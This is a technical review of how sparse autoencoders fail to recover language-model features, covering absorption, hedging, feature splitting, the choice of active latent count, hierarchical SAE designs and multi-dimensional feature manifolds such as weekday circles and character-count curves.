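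The overlap penalty can't distinguish a fault such as absorption from harmless overlap. The "cat" and "dog" latents have a cosine of 0.8 and never fire together. The "elephant" and "starts with E" latents also have a high cosine and, after absorption, never fire together. Costa and Tolooshams's measure, effective interference, is zero for both pairs, so it can't detect absorption, as they acknowledge. The penalty acts on both pairs, even if "cat" and "dog" lie close together because the language model represents them as similar.

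Changing the angle may not remove the cause of absorption either. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) analyses dictionaries that are optimal under a sparsity penalty. If one latent fires only when a more general one does, no angle between them is stable unless they coincide. Absorption makes the two mutually exclusive, which is stable. An overlap penalty therefore opposes the sparsity objective throughout training.

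*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises the *OrtSAE* penalty as indirect, because it acts on dictionary directions whereas absorption concerns which latents fire. *C²R* instead penalises splitting a feature's activations between similar latents across a batch of inputs. Suppose a feature is present with strength 1 on 100 inputs. If one latent fires on all of them, the square root of its summed squared activations is 10. If two latents fire on 50 inputs each, their square roots add up to 14.1, so penalising the total favours a single latent. To avoid merging unrelated features, *C²R* applies the penalty to each latent and its nearest neighbour, weighted by the squared cosine between the two.

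The method reportedly reduces absorption and the splitting of one feature among several latents, without a loss of reconstruction quality. Its theoretical guarantee requires a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs examined. The method still uses high cosine similarity as a sign of redundancy, so it could also merge features that are similar but distinct.

Overlap matters more when researchers change activations than when they only reconstruct them. Adding the "cat" direction to an activation also shifts the reading for "dog", even if the two never occur together in ordinary text. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) derives an upper bound on the resulting error in the model's output. Under a linear readout, this bound grows with the sum of the squared cosines between a latent and all the others, including those that never fire with it.

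In a large dictionary, the sum of a latent's squared cosines with all the other latents can't be small on average. By the Welch bound, it must average at least 27 for 65,536 latents in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. At that minimum, however, the typical cosine would be only about 0.02, so a threshold could remove most of the individual errors.

Miller and colleagues trained an SAE of this size with an overlap penalty, inserted it into Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. The penalty did not significantly change the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. When they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" while the model was solving a problem, it wrote about Aquaman and still reached the correct answer. They report that stronger penalties made such changes more isolated across tests with 12 latents for first names.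 Because they retrained the model around the new dictionary, the experiment shows that a model can solve these problems with less overlap, but not that the overlap in the original model served no purpose.

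## What does a sparse autoencoder do when it has too few features?

A sparse autoencoder with fewer latents than the network has features leaves some features out and mixes parts of them into the latents it has. Similar mixing occurs when too few latents can be active at once, even in a large dictionary. A larger dictionary reduces the mixing but often contains specific latents that activate in place of general ones. These faults come from the training objective, which can give a wrong dictionary a lower loss than the correct one.

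### What extra latents do

A small dictionary mostly covers frequent features, because they contribute most to the reconstruction error. Rarer features get their own latents as the dictionary size m grows. Other new latents divide up what a single latent covered in a smaller dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. In one of Bricken and colleagues' small dictionaries, a single latent fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger dictionary had separate latents for digits in base64, letters in base64, and base64 passages that encode ordinary text.

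Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lower-case one. Anyone who needs "starts with L" can combine the two. Across the SAEs in the paper, splitting was more common when fewer latents were active.

Reconstruction error falls slowly as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues (2024) modelled it as a power law in the number of latents, m, plus a floor that more latents could not remove. With a larger active count k, the error fell faster and the floor was lower. *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with about 50 active latents. The share of variance left unexplained was 38.7% with 2,048 latents, 34.9% with 4,096, 31.6% with 8,192 and 28.8% with 16,384. Each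 doubling removed 9 to 10% of the remaining error. At that rate, halving the error would take about 130 times as many latents, or more if there is a floor. Four sizes at one layer are too few to establish a general law.

### Hedging: one latent for two features

Suppose A and B are perpendicular features that each have strength 1 when present. A occurs on 30% of inputs, and B occurs on half of those and nowhere else. An SAE with one latent and no offset has to cover both. If its direction has cosine α with A and β with B, the average squared length that it captures is

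$$0.15\,\alpha^2 + 0.15\,(\alpha + \beta)^2$$

The first term comes from inputs with A alone, and the second from inputs with both. For a direction of length 1, the sum is largest at α = 0.85 and β = 0.53. This direction gives an average squared error of 0.057, compared with 0.15 for a latent that points exactly along A, which misses B whenever B is present.

Mixing B into the latent improves the overall reconstruction but makes the latent a worse representation of A. When only A is present, the latent fires with strength 0.85 and writes back 0.72 of A and 0.45 of B, even though B is absent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this fault feature hedging and traced it to the squared error, which is lower when the latent reconstructs both features imperfectly than when it reconstructs only one perfectly.

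They trained one-latent SAEs on two features and varied how the features occurred together. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs.

- When the second feature occurred independently on 20% of inputs, the latent learned the first feature correctly. The decoder's offset took on the second, at a strength of 0.2, which is its average.
- When the second feature occurred only with the first, on a fifth of those inputs, the latent mixed in about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because the mixture never made the latent fire more often.
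- When the second feature could also occur alone but was more common alongside the first, the latent mixed the two under a weak penalty and learned the first correctly under a strong one.
- When the second feature was less common alongside the first, the latent contained a negative amount of it. A stronger penalty didn't remove this either.

In the last two cases, an SAE with two latents learned both features correctly, so correlation alone was not the problem.

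The correct features of a language model aren't known, so Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging by adding latents. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, then continued training two copies of each, one with 64 extra latents and one without. If an old latent includes part of a feature that then gets its own latent, further training should remove that part from the old latent's direction. They measured how much of the change in the old directions lay along the new ones, and subtracted the amount that would lie along 64 random directions.

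This measure was much higher for dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the dictionaries grew but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. In one case, a new latent fired on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. The old latent's direction had apparently contained some of the CSS feature.

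The measure detects only features that the 64 new latents pick up, so it is better for comparing SAEs than for estimating the total hedging in a single SAE.

### An active count that is too small

Adding a latent for B doesn't remove the mixing in the earlier example if only one latent may be active per input (k = 1). Suppose B also occurs alone on 15% of inputs and the dictionary has a latent along B. That latent reconstructs the inputs with B alone. The other latent must reconstruct both A alone and A together with B, so its best direction is still the 0.85 and 0.53 mixture. With k = 2, latents along A and B would reconstruct every input exactly.

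Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this effect on 50 correlated features at right angles to each other in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. Each SAE had 50 latents, one for each feature. The SAE recovered the features exactly with k = 11 active latents, but with k = 5 every latent was a mixture of features. This wrong dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to five active latents.

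They also proved that when k is too small, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, so training that starts there moves away from it. The latents mix in positive amounts of features that tend to occur with their own and negative amounts of features that tend not to. A latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of a "Harry Potter" feature, which would make it confusing to read and unpredictable for steering a model.

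Setting k too high also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct at k = 18. Training could also undo this error more easily than the error from setting k too low. An SAE that started with k = 20 and gradually moved to 11 ended up with the correct features, while one that started at k = 2 kept many incorrect latents.

In the toy experiments, the correct dictionary had the higher reconstruction error at every active count below 11. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting this error against active count and preferring the design with the lower curve, which would lead them to reject the correct dictionary here.

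Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a way to choose k without knowing the features, which is to average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of dictionary directions. Mixing makes latents share components and raises this average, which was lowest at k = 11 in the toy experiments. They also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the average rose sharply when k fell below about 200. A k of about 200 also gave the best results on over 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can predict a labelled property. Many published SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents, which may be too few.

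The probing results are stronger evidence for this than the cosines. In the toy experiments, the features are perpendicular, so their cosines should be zero. But related features in a language model may really lie close together, in which case the dictionary with the smallest overlaps would be wrong. Some of the cosine curves were also nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values of k that are clearly too small.

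A whole dictionary may have no single best k. At k = 750 on Gemma 2 2B, some latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed. The best value also depends on the test. In *A is for Absorption*, first-letter latents were cleanest when about 25 to 50 latents were active in the same model's earlier layers and 50 to 100 in its later ones, though the results varied by letter.

### Absorption: a general latent with gaps

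One SAE in *A is for Absorption* had a latent that fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". Another latent fired on "short" instead. The second latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with a linear probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's cosine. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the activation.

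Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model used the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent's direction. Removing the latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S when it had to give the word's first letter. When they took the "starts with S" component out of the direction and repeated the test, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect, showing that the "short" latent had absorbed the more general "starts with S" feature.

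Absorption reduces the number of active latents without adding any error. Let the parent feature have direction $a_1$ and the child $a_2$, at right angles, each with strength 1, and suppose that the child occurs only with the parent. Chanin and colleagues describe a family of SAEs with two latents, whose encoder rows $e_1$ and $e_2$ and dictionary directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

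$$e_1 = a_1 - \delta a_2, \quad e_2 = a_2, \quad v_1 = a_1, \quad v_2 = a_2 + \delta a_1$$

When only the parent is present, the first latent fires with strength 1 and the second stays off, which is correct for any δ. When both are present, the latents fire with strengths 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1 - \delta)\,a_1 + (a_2 + \delta a_1) = a_1 + a_2$$

This is also correct for any δ, but the activations sum to 2 − δ. An L1 penalty therefore favours δ = 1, where the parent's latent does not activate whenever the child is present.

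Shi and colleagues point out that the proof covers only this family of SAEs and lets the dictionary directions grow longer. It therefore doesn't show that the best possible SAE absorbs. But absorption still lowers the sum of the activations when $v_2$ must have length 1. The latent for $v_2$ then has to fire more strongly to compensate, and the sum becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which falls from 2 without absorption to 1.41 with full absorption.

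TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but absorption also helps them, because using one latent for "short" instead of two frees one of the k active latents to reconstruct something else. The lemma in *C²R* shows that, at equal reconstruction quality, both the L1 and TopK objectives favour splitting and absorption.

Absorption isn't always complete. In a toy experiment where the parent's strength varied, the parent's latent still fired at 0.22 when parent and child both had strength 1, but didn't fire when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. One fixed direction for the pair can't represent every ratio of strengths, so the parent's latent adds a correction. Weak absorption also appeared when the child occurred with the parent only 95% of the time.

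To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens whose first letter a probe identified correctly even though none of the latents for that letter activated. They counted a case as absorption if another latent pointed slightly in the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Shi and colleagues report that the highest average rates in the sweep were about 35% of the tokens the probe classified correctly.

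The true rate may be higher, because the measure excludes partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. The measure also treats the probe's direction as the model's own feature, which may be wrong. The results cover only first letters.

Absorption rates rose with dictionary size and fell with the number of active latents. The size effect makes sense because "short" can't absorb anything until it has its own latent. Luo and colleagues' ordinary SAEs also showed more absorption at larger sizes, scoring 0.988 with 2,048 latents and 0.844 with 16,384 on a test where higher scores mean less absorption. Shrinking the dictionary to avoid absorption would bring back hedging.

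### Which pairs of latents are stable

Earlier, the instability of a parent and child latent explained why an overlap penalty works against the sparsity objective. William Dorrell's *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives that instability, and with it splitting and absorption, without assuming anything about the network's true features. The paper starts from the L1 objective and asks what must hold if no small change to the dictionary and its activations can lower the loss. For two latents, the condition concerns what the second does while the first is off. Divide the second latent's activation by its average over all inputs and subtract 1:

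$$r = \frac{z_2}{\text{average of } z_2} - 1$$

The value of r is −1 when the second latent is off and positive when it fires more strongly than average. The dictionary can be optimal only if the negative of the cosine between the two directions lies within the range of r on inputs where the first latent is off. The same must hold with the two latents swapped.

Suppose the first latent is "starts with S" and the second is "short". Whenever the first is off, the second is off too, so r is always −1. The cosine would then have to be 1, so the two directions would have to coincide.

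After absorption, the first latent is "starts with S, except short". When this latent is off, "short" is sometimes on, so r ranges from −1 to a large positive number. With a cosine of 0.71, as in the "elephant" example, the condition requires r's range to include −0.71, and it does. Swapping the latents gives the same result, so the dictionary with absorption satisfies the condition that the correct dictionary fails.

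The argument assumes an ideal encoder that always finds the best activations, and it covers only the L1 objective. Real SAEs nevertheless satisfied the paper's conditions on their training data, but they violated them more on data that was less similar. Relations between latents therefore partly reflect the training data, and an SAE trained on web text may describe other kinds of text less well.

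Splitting alone is therefore weak evidence about whether a model stores hierarchies. Luo and colleagues treat splitting as direct evidence that the model does, but Shi and colleagues argue that the objective can favour split latents even when the underlying features have no hierarchical structure. The disappearance of a general latent also doesn't show that the model lacks the general feature, because Dorrell's analysis predicts that the latent will disappear when the feature is present.

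### Using the same budget differently

Several SAE designs try to keep general latents without increasing m or k. One is the Matryoshka SAE. If its nested parts have sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{l=1}^{n} \beta_l\, \lVert x - \hat{x}_l \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_l$ uses only the first $m_l$ latents, and every weight $\beta_l$ is 1 in the standard design. If "starts with S" is in the first part and "short" is not, silence on "short" increases the first part's error. This discourages absorption, but the first part is in effect a very small SAE, so it hedges.

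Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder row, and absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues therefore varied the weights so that the two faults would cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, giving the inner part a weight of 0.25 produced almost perfect latents.

Chanin and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with five nested parts, 32,768 latents in total and k = 40. The best setting gave each part 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest part, with 128 latents, had a weight of 0.32. It outperformed both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and a test of how selectively latents affect the model's predictions, and it kept absorption low. A related test of removing misleading cues gave better results with larger inner weights, and they couldn't fully explain the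 disagreement. They also showed that one weight per part can't always balance every parent with its children.

Luo and colleagues' Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoder (HSAE) trains a separate dictionary for each level of detail. Most latents in one dictionary have a parent in the next smaller one, and training penalises any difference between a parent's contribution and the combined contribution of its children. 5% of the time, training also replaces the parent's contribution with its children's. Every 5,000 steps, the method reassigns parents by similarity and leaves the worst-fitting 20% of latents without a parent.

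The following results are for the largest of the four dictionaries, with 16,384 latents and about 50 active. Higher is better in every row.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | HSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.712 | 0.710 |
| Absorption test | 0.844 | 0.922 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.861 | 0.869 |
| Sparse probing | 0.855 | 0.873 |
| Removing misleading cues | 0.338 | 0.324 |
| Separating related attributes | 0.661 | 0.654 |

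HSAE halved the shortfall on the absorption test with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and the other differences were small. But it requires training four dictionaries with 30,720 latents in total, nearly twice as many as the largest has alone. Reading all four levels means about 200 active latents per input. A child in the hierarchy also sometimes fires without its parent.

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) design an encoder in which each general latent, or parent, has its own small dictionary of specific latents that can fire only when the parent does. If "short" is in the dictionary under "starts with S", it can't fire unless "starts with S" does. This also saves computation, because the encoder can skip the dictionaries of inactive parents. However, "short" is also an adjective, so a strict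 tree has to choose one parent for it or store it twice.

With matching pursuit, an SAE selects latents one at a time. The encoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) picks the latent closest to the activation, subtracts its contribution and then compares the remainder with the dictionary again. Similar multi-step decoding outperforms a linear readout in compressed sensing. Matching pursuit helps when overlap causes a single-pass encoder to select the wrong latents, but its steps have to run one after another. With k = 40, a straightforward version goes through the dictionary 40 times instead of once.

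Selecting latents one at a time doesn't remove the reason for absorption. A latent that combines "short" with "starts with S" accounts for both features in one step, while separate latents need two. When the number of steps is fixed, using the combined latent leaves an extra step for the rest of the activation.

These designs can't be ranked from the figures above, because the Matryoshka and HSAE experiments used different dictionary sizes and numbers of active latents. *Tree SAE* (2026), another hierarchical design, is also motivated by gaps in general latents, such as a latent for female names that doesn't activate on "Lily".

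### Is there a correct dictionary size?

Peng and colleagues argue that a sufficiently large ordinary SAE can recover general and specific features together. If activations are sparse sums of N features, which they call atomic, the correct dictionary size is N. Their theory also predicts what smaller SAEs learn, so they could test it without knowing N.

Their main theorem concerns dictionaries with fewer than N latents. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions for all features beyond the m most common. If k matches the true active count and the training data vary enough, a well-trained dictionary of size m approximately recovers every feature for which

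$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or N. Common features should therefore appear first and remain as the dictionary grows. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the feature with rank r falls as $1/r^2$, it covers only on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ features, though SAEs recovered many more in simulations.

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.

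A match required a cosine of at least 0.7, which is loose enough for a latent that mixes features to pass. The hedging latent from the earlier example has a cosine of 0.85 with feature A, so it would count as a match for A. A latent that combines a parent and child of equal strength has a cosine of 0.71 with each and would also pass. The results show that dictionaries of different sizes share many similar directions, but those directions may still be mixtures.

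The theory's most distinctive prediction is that general latents lost to splitting should return in larger dictionaries. The table gives an example from one of the embedding models, showing how often the best latent for the prefix "a" fired on inputs with each two-letter prefix, as a percentage.

| Prefix | 512 latents | 2,048 latents | 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ah | 100% | 100% | 100% |
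| ab | 96% | 24% | 95% |
| ap | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| as | 99% | 39% | 98% |

With 2,048 latents, "ab", "ap" and "as" each had their own latent, which also contained some of the "a" direction. With 131,072, these specific latents remained and the general "a" latent worked again. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of three related features, "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent, the autoencoder learns "pet" mixed with a little of each animal. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires for pets in general. With three, it can represent each feature separately, provided that two latents may be active at once.

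That condition matters because k grew with the dictionaries, from 32 at 2,048 latents to 128 at 131,072. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the larger k, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from k being too small. If so, adding latents at a fixed, small k wouldn't bring the general features back.

Dorrell, analysing the L1 objective, predicts the opposite for very wide dictionaries. The L1 penalty is lower when one latent is used instead of two, so new latents keep dividing the data until every activation direction has its own. The two results rest on different assumptions. Peng and colleagues fix k at the true active count and consider dictionaries smaller than N, while Dorrell lets the dictionary grow without limit and the penalty determines how many latents are active. Even if N exists, an SAE of that size could still learn the wrong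 latents if its sparsity setting favours latents for combinations of features.

Peng and colleagues call the internal activations of language models a natural next test. *A is for Absorption* found that absorption in these activations increased with dictionary size, at least up to 65,000 latents.

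## What happens when a concept is a curve and not a direction?

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction, however large the dictionary is. The days of the week, for example, repeat in a cycle, so they fit on a circle but not on a straight line. A circle needs two dimensions. An SAE builds activations out of single directions, so it has to divide such a concept among several latents.

A multi-dimensional feature is a property that the network represents with several coordinates instead of one strength. The activation is still a sum, but each feature now adds a point from its own subspace:

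$$x = A_1 f_1 + A_2 f_2 + \dots + A_N f_N$$

Here $f_i$ is a list of $d_i$ coordinates, and the columns of $A_i$ are $d_i$ perpendicular directions that span the subspace. A feature manifold is the curve or surface that the coordinates trace as the property changes. For a weekday circle, $d_i$ is 2, the coordinates are (cos θ, sin θ) times a strength, and θ increases by about 51 degrees from one day to the next.

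### Weekdays and months

A definition of a two-dimensional feature has to exclude mere pairs of one-dimensional features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, for example, while dog breeds might each have their own direction and never be active together. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate always leaves at most two possible values for the other.

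Real data only approximate these conditions, so Engels and colleagues measured how far each candidate departs from them. They grouped SAE latents by cosine similarity and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. Weekdays and months each formed a circle in the right order in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and so did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th for irreducibility out of 1,000 groups.

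A circle in a plot of a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", about as many as guessing would get. Mistral 7B answered 31 and Llama 3 8B answered 29, and both did much better on similar questions about months. To test whether these two models used their circles, Engels and colleagues moved the activation at the word "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this edit shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day.

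Engels and colleagues also tested points inside and outside Mistral's circle, and found that the model's answer depended on the point's angle. Phrases for very late on a given day were slightly closer to the next day, so the circle can represent times between its seven points.

Such circles may come from the training text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives them by assuming that how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Simple word embeddings, trained only on counts of words occurring together, contain similar shapes. This may be why GPT-2 has a weekday circle but can't do weekday arithmetic.

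### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies a quantity with 150 values instead of seven, the number of characters in the current line of text. In text with a fixed line width, a line ends when the next word would not fit, so a model has to track this number to predict line breaks. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, does this well, although it receives tokens rather than individual characters.

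The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions are needed to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe still explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, so a good linear fit doesn't show that the model stores the count along one direction. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activation's position in the six dimensions with the average for a different count, and this changed whether the model predicted a line break.

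The number of dimensions is a compromise between space and resolution. Suppose neighbouring counts must lie a distance of 1 apart for later layers to distinguish them. To simplify the geometry, let the counts wrap round, as in Gurnee and colleagues' toy models. A circle goes round once. Adding a constant and a second rotation at twice the speed gives a curve in five dimensions, where R is the length of every vector:

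$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{5}}\left(1,\ \sqrt{2}\cos\theta,\ \sqrt{2}\sin\theta,\ \sqrt{2}\cos 2\theta,\ \sqrt{2}\sin 2\theta\right)$$

| Arrangement of 150 counts | Dimensions | Length of the longest vector |
|---|---|---|
| Points along one direction | 1 | 150 |
| Circle | 2 | 24 |
| Curve with two rotations | 5 | 17 |
| Perpendicular directions | 150 | 0.71 |

Language models rescale their activations between layers, so very long vectors are a problem. Each faster rotation uses two more dimensions but moves neighbouring points on the curve further apart without lengthening the vectors.

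The faster rotation also makes distant counts overlap. On the five-dimensional curve, the cosine between two points falls from 1 to −0.25 as they move 108 degrees apart, then rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in Haiku's activations. They equate it with the interference in superposition because it comes from fitting many values into few dimensions.

The extra dimensions also help the model compare the count with the line width, which it stores on a second curve. An attention head, which compares activations at different positions in the text, rotates one curve to line up with the other at a small offset. This raises the largest cosine between the two sets of probe directions from about 0.25 to nearly 1, so the head responds when the line is almost full. If each quantity had only one direction, the head could only multiply count by width, and that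 product doesn't peak where the two match.

### How an SAE covers a curve

Two perpendicular directions can reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1 if their activations can be negative. An SAE's activations can't be negative, but it can use four latents pointing right, left, up and down. A point at 30 degrees then activates "right" with strength 0.87 and "up" with strength 0.50, which reconstructs the point exactly. Three latents 120 degrees apart would also work, but with larger activations.

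If only one latent can be active at a time, no finite number of latents reconstructs the whole circle exactly. With n evenly spaced latents, the error is largest halfway between two neighbours, where it is sin(180°/n). The table also shows how the L1 penalty changes when two neighbouring latents can be active together and reconstruct every point exactly.

| Latents on the circle | Largest error, one active | Average sum of activations, two active |
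|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.13 | 1.01 |
| 315 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of the first result. For a feature of radius 1 that fills part of the sphere in its $d_i$ dimensions, an SAE with k active latents, fewer than $d_i$, needs a number of latents of at least the order of

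$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d_i - k)/k}$$

to keep every error below ε. For a circle with one active latent, the number grows as 1/ε. For an eight-dimensional feature it grows as $1/\varepsilon^7$.

In simulations with TopK SAEs, Dalili and Mahdavi counted the latents that made up 90% of each feature's reconstruction. A 16-dimensional feature took about 32 latents when 64 could be active on each input. When the limit was 32 active latents, it took 647. A four-dimensional feature took about 8 under both limits. The counts of 32 and 8 are two latents per dimension, the same ratio as the four latents on the circle.

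As Dorrell predicts for wide dictionaries, an L1 penalty favours adding more latents even when enough can be active at once to reconstruct the feature. With the four latents above, the activations for a point at 45 degrees sum to 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, but they sum to only 1 if the point has its own latent. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a feature spread evenly over a sphere and a moderate penalty, adding any new direction to a perpendicular set lowers the loss. The proof assumes ideal activations and doesn't cover TopK.

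*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) names different ways an SAE can cover a curve. The SAE captures the curve if one small group of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the curve occupies, reconstructs every point. It shatters the curve if separate latents cover separate stretches. Dilution is a mixture of the two, in which the latents for different stretches overlap but no small group accounts for the whole curve.

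Bhalla and colleagues first trained TopK SAEs on sums of known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices. With very few active latents, the SAEs shattered the shapes. They captured the shapes best with about four active latents, and larger numbers led to dilution.

They then trained five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B. For each known curve, they picked latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. On average, the explained variance levelled off only well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions, which indicates dilution. Some excess is unavoidable, because non-negative latents need at least three directions to go round a circle. On the curve for calendar years, some latents carried information about the decade and others fired on years with the same last digit. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post from the company behind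 the research, describes two latents on the temperature curve, one that fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat.

Haiku's counting latents overlap in a similar way. Ten of them cover the 150 counts. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and two or three are active at a time. Together they reproduce the six-dimensional curve closely, apart from slight kinks.

Finding all the latents for one curve is hard when nobody knows the curve in advance. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by cosine similarity, but this would fail to group the latents on the four-latent circle, where "right" and "up" are perpendicular and "right" and "left" are opposite. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped latents that fired together more or less often than their individual firing rates would predict. This separated latents for colours, days and temperature more clearly than cosine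 similarity did, though the comparison used only three latents for each. The method also found an unfamiliar curve for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

Dalili and Mahdavi instead train latents in groups that switch on together. On GPT-2, they used groups of six, with 20 groups active at once. For families such as weekdays and colours, one group identified which member was present with 86% accuracy, compared with 69% for up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE. The grouped SAE preserved slightly less of the model's ability to predict text (98.7% against 99.7%). Automated descriptions also predicted its activity less accurately, perhaps because one description has to cover several related values.

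### Which shapes an encoder can pick out

The encoder limits which parts of a curve, or which concepts, a single latent can detect. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. If three concepts lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 along the same direction, a latent can fire on the third alone, or on the second and third, but not on the second alone.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) tested this limit on clusters of points in a plane. It scored each latent by F1, which combines missed and false detections and equals 1 when there are none. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents that scored 1 on an outer cluster, but none that scored above 0.5 on an inner cluster that no straight line could separate from the others.

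In a TopK SAE, latents compete for the k places, so each one is active in a wedge-shaped region around its direction. This makes TopK better at separating concepts by angle than by length. But using a fixed number of latents is a disadvantage when concepts differ in complexity. Hindupur and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on clusters that occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. The SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs could use more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters.

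Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, an encoder that measures each activation's distance from learned points and lets the number of active latents vary. It detected both the inner and the outer cluster perfectly. In an image model, it also had the most selective latents for each class of object. But the experiments focused on mutually exclusive concepts. SpaDE may not keep its advantage when many features add up in one activation, because the activation's distance from a learned point then depends on all of them.

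A concept that no single latent isolates is not necessarily missing from the reconstruction, since several latents may still represent it together.

### Common curves and rare features

If extra latents keep improving the fit to a common curve, a larger dictionary may use them for that curve instead of for rare features. Suppose a circle is present on 1% of inputs and an undiscovered feature on 0.001%. A latent that lowers the loss on the circle by 0.2 percentage points then reduces the total loss twice as much as one that eliminates the rare feature's loss.

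Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this into a model of how an SAE divides its m latents:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = m$$

Here $p_i$ is the fraction of inputs on which feature $i$ is present, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature when it has $n_i$ latents. The model assumes that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and never share latents, so it leaves out absorption.

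If every feature is a single direction, the model gives the familiar result that larger dictionaries reach rarer features. For curves, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$ and that the frequency of the feature with rank i falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. When β is larger than α, the number of discovered features grows in proportion to m. When β is smaller, it grows only as

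$$m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds about five times as many features. In one simulation, most of the latents went to a single common curve with a very small β, and an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

In tests on artificial hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty kept improving as the number of latents grew to 10,000, with β around 0.05. But when the points' radii varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. JumpReLU SAEs levelled off at the same point. Varying the radius is more realistic, since the circles that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 also vary in radius.

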